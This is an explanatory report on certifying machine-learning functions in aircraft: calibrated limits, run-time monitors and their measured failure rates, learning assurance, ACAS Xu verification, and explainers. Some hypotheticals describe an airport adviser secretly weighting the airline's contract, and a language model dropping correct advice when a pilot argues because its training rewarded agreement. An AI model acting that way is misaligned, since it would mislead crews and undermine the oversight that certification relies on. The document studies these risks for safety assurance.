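| All | 10,000 | 9,006 | 90.1% |

The limit meets its 90% target but is useless in emergencies. On the Hapag-Lloyd flight to Vienna, which had its landing gear stuck down, a 150 kg fuel margin calibrated on flights with the gear up would have been much too small.

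Developers can calibrate the limit separately for damaged aircraft, which gives that group its own guarantee. Even a 90% limit then needs at least nine flights by damaged aircraft, and with only nine, q̂ is the largest error among them. Developers also have to define the group in advance, and the software has to detect in flight that an aircraft belongs to it.

When operating conditions differ from the calibration data, even the average guarantee fails. Suppose developers calibrated the limit on summer flights, and winter winds double every error. The 150 kg limit then holds only on flights whose summer error would have been at most 75 kg, perhaps 60% of them. The guarantee assumes that a new flight's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration errors, but winter errors tend to rank higher. The display would still subtract 150 kg, with no sign that anything had changed.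 An airline could detect the change by comparing predictions with the fuel left after landing, but only for the airport the crew chose, so it could not check the prediction for B if they landed elsewhere.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor on the inputs might catch such a change before the prediction goes wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the training data may not cover the whole operational design domain, and that a model may also have learned poorly from the data it had. A model can therefore be unable to handle an input that is within the stated limits.

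Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images:

- The operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and banked no more than 10 degrees.
- The training-data monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any one of these is more extreme than in nearly all training images.
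- The internal monitor compares values near the end of the network with those from correct detections in training, and rejects outputs whose values fall outside the recorded ranges.

The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard for the position of the box. Each result in the table is a share of all images.

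| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors missed 52% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs. About three in four rejections were false alarms. Of the outputs that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong, not much better than the 20.2% without any monitor.

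Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the monitors caught errors on 9.7% of images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. Only the internal monitor clearly beat chance, since 38% of the outputs it rejected were wrong. The operating-domain monitor is justified on other grounds, because the developers had trained the network only for that domain and a correct output outside it is partly luck. Dario and colleagues consider the rate of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

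The training-data monitor did better on images the researchers had degraded. It rejected every image with heavy defocus blur, on which the network was wrong 62% of the time. But it also rejected nearly every image with slight noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them, and it missed 85% of the errors under medium frosted blur. The internal monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise.

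### Unusual combinations and missing inputs

Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations. In Arnold and colleagues' simulated take-off from Telluride, the temperature was 39°C. An adviser's training data might include desert airports near sea level at 39°C and high mountain airports in winter, but no high airport in such heat. The temperature and the elevation would each pass a range check.

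One remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how inputs vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training data. Suppose altitude and speed have a correlation of 0.95. An aircraft two standard deviations above average in both has D = 2.0, while one that is two above in altitude but two below in speed has D = 12.6. A limit of three standard deviations on each input would accept both aircraft.

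False alarms also add up across separate checks. If an adviser has 19 independent inputs and each check rejects 1% of normal values, the adviser will raise a false alarm on 17% of normal flights.

A better distance measure doesn't help when the important factor is not among the inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the system did not measure the traffic at Hanover, so a monitor on its inputs would have had no basis for an alert.

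A network can also fail on an input that looks normal. Valentin and colleagues argue that an image may pass the input checks and produce a confident output even though the network has not found the features it normally relies on. Their monitor, which looks for 34 internal patterns, calculates the probability that the image is usable as

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼ·aⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

where σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is active and 0 otherwise. Each active pattern can only raise p. If none is active, p is at most 0.5, so the monitor treats an image as unusable unless it finds evidence to the contrary. This is a safer default than accepting everything that no rule prohibits.

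### A simple rule around a learned function

In run-time assurance, engineers place a simple, verified monitor between the learned function and the people or systems that use its output. The monitor passes the output on, limits it or replaces it with a fallback. If a learned autopilot function commands 40 degrees of bank and the limit is 30, the monitor passes on 30. If the adviser recommends an airport with a 1,500-metre runway and the aircraft needs 1,800, the monitor removes that airport. A certifier can check either rule without understanding the network. Dario and colleagues note that these monitors work well when sensors can measure the relevant conditions and engineers can state the hazard precisely.

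The landing model uses a more elaborate rule, adapted from the way satellite navigation receivers detect faulty signals:

1. Calculate the aircraft's position and attitude from the four predicted runway corners.
2. Calculate where the real runway's corners would appear in the image from there.
3. Divide each difference from the predicted corners by the model's stated uncertainty, square the results and add them up.
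4. Reject the output if the sum is too large.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude account for six, which leaves two as a check. If the model's uncertainties are right, the sum exceeds 9.2 in only 1% of fault-free cases. The researchers simulated a fault by misplacing the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the rule clearly separated these cases from normal ones.

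The rule cannot detect an error that moves all four corners consistently, because the shifted corners may fit another plausible position perfectly. It also depends on calibration. Under the paper's own formula, enlarging the stated uncertainties by 20% divides the sum by 1.44, which makes the model's error estimates more cautious but the check less sensitive. The paper nevertheless recommends slight underconfidence, on the grounds that it keeps the check sensitive.

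The choice of the best diversion is harder to protect with a monitor, because no simple rule defines "best". A monitor that requires an adequate runway and good weather passes both A and B. It would not detect that the adviser chose B for the airline's ground-handling contract, or that a language model chose A because it came first on the list. To catch these errors, the monitor would have to determine which airport was better, which would make it a diversion adviser itself. A rule that requires a nearby hospital would suit the sick passenger but could exclude the nearest runway when there is smoke in the cabin.

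Run-time limits can still make the worst errors less severe. If the monitor's data is sound, the crew might get a poor choice among usable airports, but not an unusable one. If the monitor uses the same outdated weather report as the adviser, both will accept a fogbound airport, so the monitor needs a separate source or at least a limit on the report's age.

### When the monitor objects

The crew cannot tell what to do from a warning such as "outside operating domain" alone. Under EXP-18, the applicant must provide procedures, which should depend on the cause of the warning. If the forecast for A is uncertain, the crew can request the latest weather. If the aircraft is damaged, they should disregard the fuel predictions for every airport and calculate the fuel themselves. The adviser could also fall back to a plain list of usable airports, sorted by flying time.

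EXP-19 requires that the crew receive the information early enough to act on it. A warning about the fuel prediction is of little use after the aircraft has passed the last airport it could have reached safely.

The confidence threshold in EXP-07 is also hard to set. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the adviser would withhold A when its weather had an 80% chance of staying good, even though A's expected score of 0.78 would beat B's 0.7. Showing the probability beside the alternative would preserve that information but give the crew more to read.

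Crews would learn to ignore a monitor that often raised false alarms. Rare emergencies are also the most likely to fall outside the training data, so even a monitor that works correctly may withdraw the advice just as the crew's workload peaks. Crews would therefore have to practise diversions in which the adviser stops giving advice partway through.

### Recording for investigators

EASA wants recordings for three purposes. Airlines use them to monitor safety in daily operation. The applicant uses them to look for deviations from expected behaviour, such as inputs drifting from the original assumptions. Accident investigators use them to reconstruct what happened, and only this purpose requires crash-protected memory on board.

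Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. For an investigation, the data should show the sequence of inputs and outputs, any unexpected behaviour, and any breakdown in cooperation between the system and the crew. EASA notes that showing such a breakdown may require recording voices, or images of what the crew did at their workstation. The memory must keep its contents for long periods without power, and investigators need tools to convert the data into a readable form.

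For f, an investigator can recalculate every score from the recorded R, W and M and see why A came first. For a large model, the recorded inputs and outputs don't show whether it chose A because of the hospital or because A was at the top of the list.

To find out, investigators would have to rerun the model with changed inputs. They would need the exact model version, the complete prompt with any retrieved manual pages, and the settings and random seed that produced the answer. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for EXP-09 mention none of these specifically. If the manufacturer had since updated the model and kept no copy of the old version, investigators could test only the new one, which might behave differently.

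Recording the internal values as well would take a lot of memory. A language model with 80 layers of 8,192 two-byte values produces about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. A small vision model is much easier to record. Valentin and colleagues summarise each image with at most eight active patterns out of 512, so a recorder could store these patterns for a whole approach.

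According to Halldale, ECA considers systems unsuitable for such applications if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Recordings can track the inputs and the final output. To explain how a large model processed those inputs, investigators would need interpretability methods such as circuit tracing, which often fails to give a satisfying account.

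## Certifying a learned function

Recordings help only after something has gone wrong. Before a system flies, the certification authority wants evidence that its developers have found and removed the errors in it. For conventional systems, two industry documents describe how to produce that evidence. ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers the software.

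### From requirement to tested code

In outline, the two documents lead developers through five steps:

1. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what could happen if each one failed or misbehaved. The worst effect sets the development assurance level (DAL) which, in The Air Current's summary, runs from A for potentially catastrophic effects to E for none.
2. They write requirements for the aircraft and divide them among its systems, then among single items of software and hardware. They also validate the requirements, which means checking that they are correct and complete.
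3. Programmers refine the software requirements until they can write code from them, and record the links in both directions. Every requirement must lead to some code, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements and run them.
5. They measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised.

DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. The coverage rules also get stricter from level D to level A. Suppose programmers write the airport score f as two instructions: add 0.6 if R and W are both 1, and add 0.2 if M is 1.

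| Level | What the tests must exercise | Enough for f (values of R, W, M) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | 1,1,1 |
| B | Also every decision, both true and false | 1,1,1 and 0,1,0 |
| A | Also every condition, shown to change the decision by itself | 1,1,1 and 0,1,0 and 1,0,0 |

Coverage is useful because it exposes code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer added "add 0.3 if the airline has a contract at this airport", no requirement would mention contracts, so no test would trigger the line. The coverage tool would mark it as never executed, and someone would have to explain why it was there.

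### Full coverage from a single test

The same score can also come from a very small neural network:

f = 0.1 + 0.6·max(0, R + W − 1) + 0.2·M

For yes-or-no inputs, this gives exactly the same eight scores as before. Now suppose training had produced slightly different weights:

g = 0.1 + 0.6·max(0, W) + 0.2·M

The functions f and g run the same code, which multiplies, adds and takes a maximum. They differ only in two stored numbers, the weight on R and the constant inside the maximum. A test with all inputs at 1 executes every statement and gives 0.9 for both functions. A second test with bad weather and no hospital (1,0,0) exercises the other side of the maximum and gives 0.1 for both. But g does not depend on the runway, so it gives 0.9 to an airport where the aircraft cannot stop.

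Larger networks have the same problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that a single test case can give 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The three engineers, from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also find problems at the other steps. The intended behaviour comes from examples instead of written requirements, and nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement. Developers also train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones on the aircraft, which can change its outputs slightly.

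A tester who knows that runways matter can still write the test "short runway, good weather, hospital nearby", and g would fail it. But the developer loses the assurance that no unexplained behaviour remains after testing. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), programmers can trace the code that runs a network to the network's definition, because that code is ordinary software, but they can't trace the definition to the system's requirements.

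### Three billion hours

If nobody can read the network, one might hope to fly it until its reliability is beyond doubt. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failure in n hours is exp(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

| Failure condition | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each |
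|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 27 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7.5 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 750 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and any change to the software restarts the count of test hours. Those hours must also resemble real operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, but images of the same runway in the same light are far from 108,000 independent tests.

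A diversion adviser is harder to test than a system in constant use. Suppose a crew diverts once in 2,000 flight hours and the adviser is allowed to mislead the crew dangerously at most once in 10 million flight hours. That allows one dangerous error in 5,000 diversions, and demonstrating that rate requires 15,000 diversions without such an error. Simulation can supply that many diversions, but only if the simulated emergencies are realistic.

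The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, as Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993. Aviation therefore assigns software no failure rate, and the safety analysis calculates rates only for hardware. Developing an item to level A means that the developer followed the most rigorous process available for removing errors, not that the item fails once in a billion hours.

A learned component doesn't fit this division, because it makes errors even when its developers have made none. A runway detector that misses 1% of runways in its test set may contain no bug. EASA therefore departs from the practice for software. In Issue 2's safety assessment, the applicant defines performance measures for the learned component and includes its errors in the analysis of failure conditions, much like the failure rate of a pump. If the measured error rate is too high, the designer has to add a way to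 catch the errors, such as an independent sensor or run-time monitor.

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The safety target can be the same for both while the evidence differs, so assessing a network on its error rate need not be unfair, even though handwritten software has none on paper. Reviewers can read a handwritten rule and trace it to its purpose. The developer of a network cannot offer that evidence, so measured errors partly take its place.

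### Assuring the learning

EASA's substitute for the missing links is learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA inserts a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. The developer collects and checks data, trains a model, tests it, converts it for the aircraft's computer and tests it again. Several of the objectives show what this involves for the airport adviser:

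| Objective | What it asks for | For the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Data that meet stated quality requirements | Correct weather reports, runway lengths and labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, tested on independent data | Wrong first choices at airports absent from the training data |
| LM-03 | An identified training environment, qualified if the applicant relies on it | Named versions of the training software |
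| LM-04 | A quantified limit on how much worse the model does on new cases | "At most 2% more errors than in testing" |
| LM-06 | Proof that conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model | The same ranking on board as in the laboratory |

The data must be complete, covering the whole operational design domain, and representative, with cases appearing about as often as they do in service. These two demands conflict. If smoke in the cabin occurs in one diversion in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 diversions contains about one such case. Adding 500 more such cases makes the set more complete but less representative. Developers can resolve this by using separate test sets for average performance and for emergencies.

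The number of examples needed to cover the domain also grows quickly with the number of factors. Seven factors divided into five bands each give 78,125 combinations, so ten examples of each would take 781,250 diversions. DLR's survey, which had seven factors, contained 36 airports.

LM-04 is perhaps the most difficult objective in the table. Under a classic type of bound, the true error exceeds the training error by at most roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures the model's complexity. For a large network, d is at least comparable with the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 100,000 images, the bound is about √10, or 320 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

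EASA commissioned the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project to look for workable methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and finished in 2024. They tried methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and the drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. They found useful tools for particular kinds of data but none that suits all of them, and the theoretical limits on generalisation proved too loose for large networks. Applicants must therefore rely mostly on careful testing, whose results apply only to conditions like those in the test data.

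Another gap lies between describing a system's use and describing its data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA requires both descriptions but prescribes no method for either. Their framework, developed at DLR, has five steps:

1. Describe the concept of operations, including who uses the system, for which tasks, and what happens when it leaves its intended conditions.
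2. Tabulate the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system must work.
3. Break the system into functions and mark those that a learned component will perform.
4. Derive that component's operational design domain, with a range and a distribution for each parameter.
5. Use the result to choose the model's inputs.

For the adviser, the description in step 2 might be "European airports in winter". Step 4 would turn this into temperatures from −30 to 15°C, the share of runways that are wet or icy, and the usual age of a weather report. An assessor could then trace the inputs back to the intended use and notice that no parameter describes traffic at the airport, the omission that misled pilots about Hanover. But the framework helps only if someone thinks of traffic in step 1.

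Werner and colleagues applied their method to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had produced for the same use. They say the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete safety argument by itself.

### Where the standards stand

Industry's counterpart to learning assurance is ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication was due at the time in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

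The first issue of the standard will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. This could easily happen with a diversion adviser, which needs level B if sending a crew short of fuel to a fogbound airport counts as hazardous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial position is similar, since it excludes learned components at levels A and B.

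The first issue of ED-324 also leaves out human factors. The committee is preparing a separate report on them, also due at the end of 2026, and another on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027. An applicant could therefore follow ED-324 completely and get no guidance from it on whether pilots understand the system's explanations.

The FAA started from individual projects. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and leaves learning AI for later research. It encourages companies to begin with functions of low criticality and to agree on the evidence case by case in issue papers. Collins Aerospace did this with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D because it only advises and the pilot stays in the loop. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training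 data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper explaining how this evidence can satisfy the rules.

This is the closest precedent for a diversion adviser, but it is a limited one. The network replaces an existing algorithm that takes more computing power, so engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer and compare it with the network's output. They can't check a diversion adviser this way, because nobody has an algorithm that calculates the best diversion.

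The roadmap scheduled draft policy documents for late 2024 and papers on specific uses for early 2026, but set no date for an advisory circular, the usual form of general guidance. It estimated that the FAA and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. Research for higher levels continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. According to the roadmap, however, the existing regulations should suffice for learned AI, and the gap is in the guidance that supports them.

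One candidate for filling it is a set of three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour matches what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system does what the definition requires in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything it does beyond the definition causes no unacceptable harm.

The developer argues for each property with whatever evidence fits. The intent property makes alignment part of certification, though under another name. An adviser in which M stands for the airline's ground-handling contract may be perfectly correct, but it fails on intent. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, since unexplained behaviour can stay hidden in a network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the approach to an example system at the highest design assurance level. It is a research exercise,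 not an approval.

### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification is stronger than testing because it can prove that a requirement holds for every input in a stated range. For example, the small networks f and g might be required to score any airport with an inadequate runway below 0.7. For such an airport, R is 0, and W and M can take any value from 0 to 1. In f, R + W − 1 then lies between −1 and 0, so the maximum is always 0 and the score lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which proves that f meets the requirement. In g, the score can reach 0.9, and a verification tool would return the counterexample of an inadequate runway, good weather and a nearby hospital.

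Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu in 2017 with a tool called Reluplex. Researchers had replaced the system's table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 hidden units that output max(0, x), so every unit is either on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by calculating bounds, as in the example above, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it must.

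| Property | Networks checked | Result | Average time per solved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft straight ahead and approaching never gets "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 11 minutes |
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 2.7 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 39 minutes for the false cases |
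| A sufficiently distant aircraft gets "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | None |

The counterexamples may be as valuable as the proofs, because each gives engineers an exact situation to examine. A property can be false without implying a collision risk, for example when "clear of conflict" has the worst score in a situation where any advisory would be safe.

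Verification tools have become much faster since. In the annual competition for neural network verification, the best tools settle nearly all of the 186 ACAS Xu cases within about two minutes each. Competitors have also verified image networks with millions of parameters and, for very small changes to an image, one with 138 million. But Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows steeply with network size.

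For most cockpit uses, stating the property to be proved is harder than proving it. Engineers can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for three or four numbers, but they can't express "the image contains a runway" as ranges for 786,432 colour values. For images, they can therefore prove only that slight changes to one particular image leave the output nearly the same. For a diversion adviser with numerical inputs, they could prove that a longer runway never lowers an airport's score, but not that the adviser picks the best airport, because they have no formula for "best".

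A proof about a network also depends on how the aircraft runs it. Most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 2020 Jia and Rinard used this difference to find inputs that violated properties verifiers had declared proved. Proving a property of a single advisory also does not show that a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. When networks are used to compress a table, designers can avoid part of the problem with a hybrid design that Werner and colleagues call a Safety Net, which saves memory with networks but still guarantees correct data. This is possible because the original table supplies the right answer for every entry.

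### Can an explanation count as evidence?

Explanations can contribute to a certification argument if the applicant states what each one is supposed to show and tests that claim, but they cannot replace performance tests or proofs. There is still a serious case for giving them more weight than they have now.

Vinuesa and colleagues argue that certification based on performance alone leaves the limits of a model's validity, its hidden biases and its ways of failing poorly understood. They compare explaining a model to inspecting the inside of a structural part that has passed its load tests. They propose that engineers check explanations against known physics, so an adviser that treated a stronger tailwind as helping a landing would fail. Engineers would also watch how explanations change under unusual conditions, which may reveal trouble before the outputs go wrong, and treat inconsistent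 attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain.

The 3/n rule supports the use of explanations, because it means no test programme can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Certification has therefore always relied on insight into the design as well as on test results. Neural networks remove most of that insight, and explanations are among the few ways to recover some of it. Explanations also address innocuity directly. For example, the FAA's blur maps showed that a landing network depended partly on the surroundings of the runway at Buochs, a dependence that an average error would not have revealed.

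The objections mostly concern how much such evidence can show. The first is that an explanation covers only the output it explains. If assessors examine 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations and find sound reasons for all of them, the same arithmetic applies, and up to 0.3% of recommendations could still rest on bad reasons. Explanations can prove that a fault exists, as in the case of the snow behind the wolves, but they cannot rule out faults in outputs that nobody examined.

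An explanation must be both true to the network and meaningful to the assessor, which is hard to achieve. Assessors tend to accept reasons they expected, so a method that always highlights the runway will satisfy them whether or not the network uses the runway. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that even a mathematically faithful explanation offers no basis for accountability if regulators or engineers cannot interpret it.

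Counterfactuals and formal properties come closest to what certification requires, because they make claims that anyone can check. For example, "a longer runway never lowers the score" is a kind of explanation, and a verifier can prove it.

The problem may disappear for small, readable models. If a program learns the two-rule list for airports from data, engineers can review and justify each rule, adopt it as a requirement, and write ordinary code for it under DO-178C. Learning has then only helped to write the requirements, so there is no network to certify. This approach is already doubtful for DLR's 20-rule system, in which each rule has a weight for each of 19 inputs. Reviewers would have to justify 380 weights, as well as the conditions under which each rule applies.

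### The explainer is avionics software too

A post-hoc explainer that runs in the cockpit is another program on the aircraft, with its own functions, failures and development assurance level. Its worst failure is to give a convincing but wrong reason. If the adviser recommends a fogbound airport and the explainer displays "weather good", the crew may skip the check that would have caught the error. The explainer could then need the same assurance level as the adviser, and it would be hard to justify a lower one by saying that it only explains.

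Testing the explainer's code is feasible. With three inputs, a tester can calculate the Shapley values by hand and compare them with the program's output. Validation, which checks that the requirement itself is right, is much harder. A program may implement the requirement "display the Shapley values against an all-zero baseline" without a bug and still lead a captain to expect that fog would lower airport A's score by only 0.3. The program would satisfy DO-178C because the error is in the requirement, and only studies with pilots are likely to expose it.

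The explainer must also give repeatable results, or a failed test might pass on the next attempt. Even with LIME's random seed fixed, processors that add numbers in varying order can produce tiny rounding differences, and the developer has to show that these never change the display.

The explanation method's running time also needs a limit. Avionics engineers calculate the longest time a program can take and reserve that much for it, so that one function cannot delay another. LIME with 5,000 altered copies takes a predictable half second, at a tenth of a millisecond per run. The running time of a search for counterfactuals may be harder to predict. With 16 yes-or-no inputs, changing each input alone and then each pair takes 136 runs, or about 14 milliseconds. If none of these changes alters the advice, the search can continue through all 65,535 combinations, which takes 6.6 seconds. With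 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, and the full search would take about 30 hours. A certifiable version would stop after the pairs and display "no simple change alters this advice", and pilots would have to know that this does not mean the advice is certain.

These limits do not apply to an explainer that engineers use only on the ground. But if the engineers rely on its output as evidence without checking it independently, the explainer becomes a development tool that needs qualification under another standard, DO-330.

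The FAA's roadmap requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, even if the developer has only added data collected in service. The explainer's code may stay the same, but the evidence that its output is faithful came from tests on the old model. The developer has to repeat those tests, check whether the baseline still makes sense, and find out whether the displayed reasons have changed enough for pilots to need training.

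Converting a model for use on the aircraft can also create a mismatch between its explanations and its recommendations. Suppose the original model scores A at 0.705 and B at 0.700, and compression shifts scores by up to 0.01. The version on board may then score B higher. An explanation that engineers validated on the original model would justify A, although the crew receives B. EASA's rule on conversion covers the model, and applicants would be wise to apply it to the explanations too.

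### Preference-trained and general-purpose models

All these methods assume a narrow function with a right answer for each training example. A model trained on pilots' preferences has no such answers. Its developer can report that it agrees with captains in 88% of comparisons, but not how serious the disagreements are in the other 12%. To certify the model, someone would have to write down which disagreements are dangerous and test those separately. Doing so would supply part of the missing requirements, which the developers of ACAS X wrote from the start as a list of penalties.

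The first issue of ED-324 does not cover reinforcement learning, the usual last stage of such training. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 does, but it is still a draft.

General-purpose models raise further problems. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so a table of parameter ranges cannot describe the operational design domain. The aircraft manufacturer may not know what the training data contained, in which case it cannot show that it has met the data objectives. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the manufacturer must either keep an old version for years or assure each new one.

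Narrowing the task removes much of this difficulty. If the language model only reads weather reports and leaves the ranking to f, its output W is either correct or incorrect, and testers can count the errors. If it makes none in 3,000 independent reports, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. That alone would not be enough for a hazardous failure condition, but an independent rule-based check of the same reports could catch many of the remaining errors. The explanation "weather above minima at A, according to the 14:20 report" would then come from a value that f used in the ranking.

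A free conversation with the adviser fits the current framework much less well. The FAA's roadmap tells developers to treat AI as a computer and never as a human. It says AI "cannot be a copilot" and that pilots must not regard it as someone with whom they can reason or negotiate. A language model that answers "why not B?" in fluent sentences invites pilots to do both. If the captain argues, the model may drop correct advice because its training rewarded agreement. A certifier would have to treat this as a failure mode and test for it, for instance by having pilots object to correct advice and counting how often the model abandons it.
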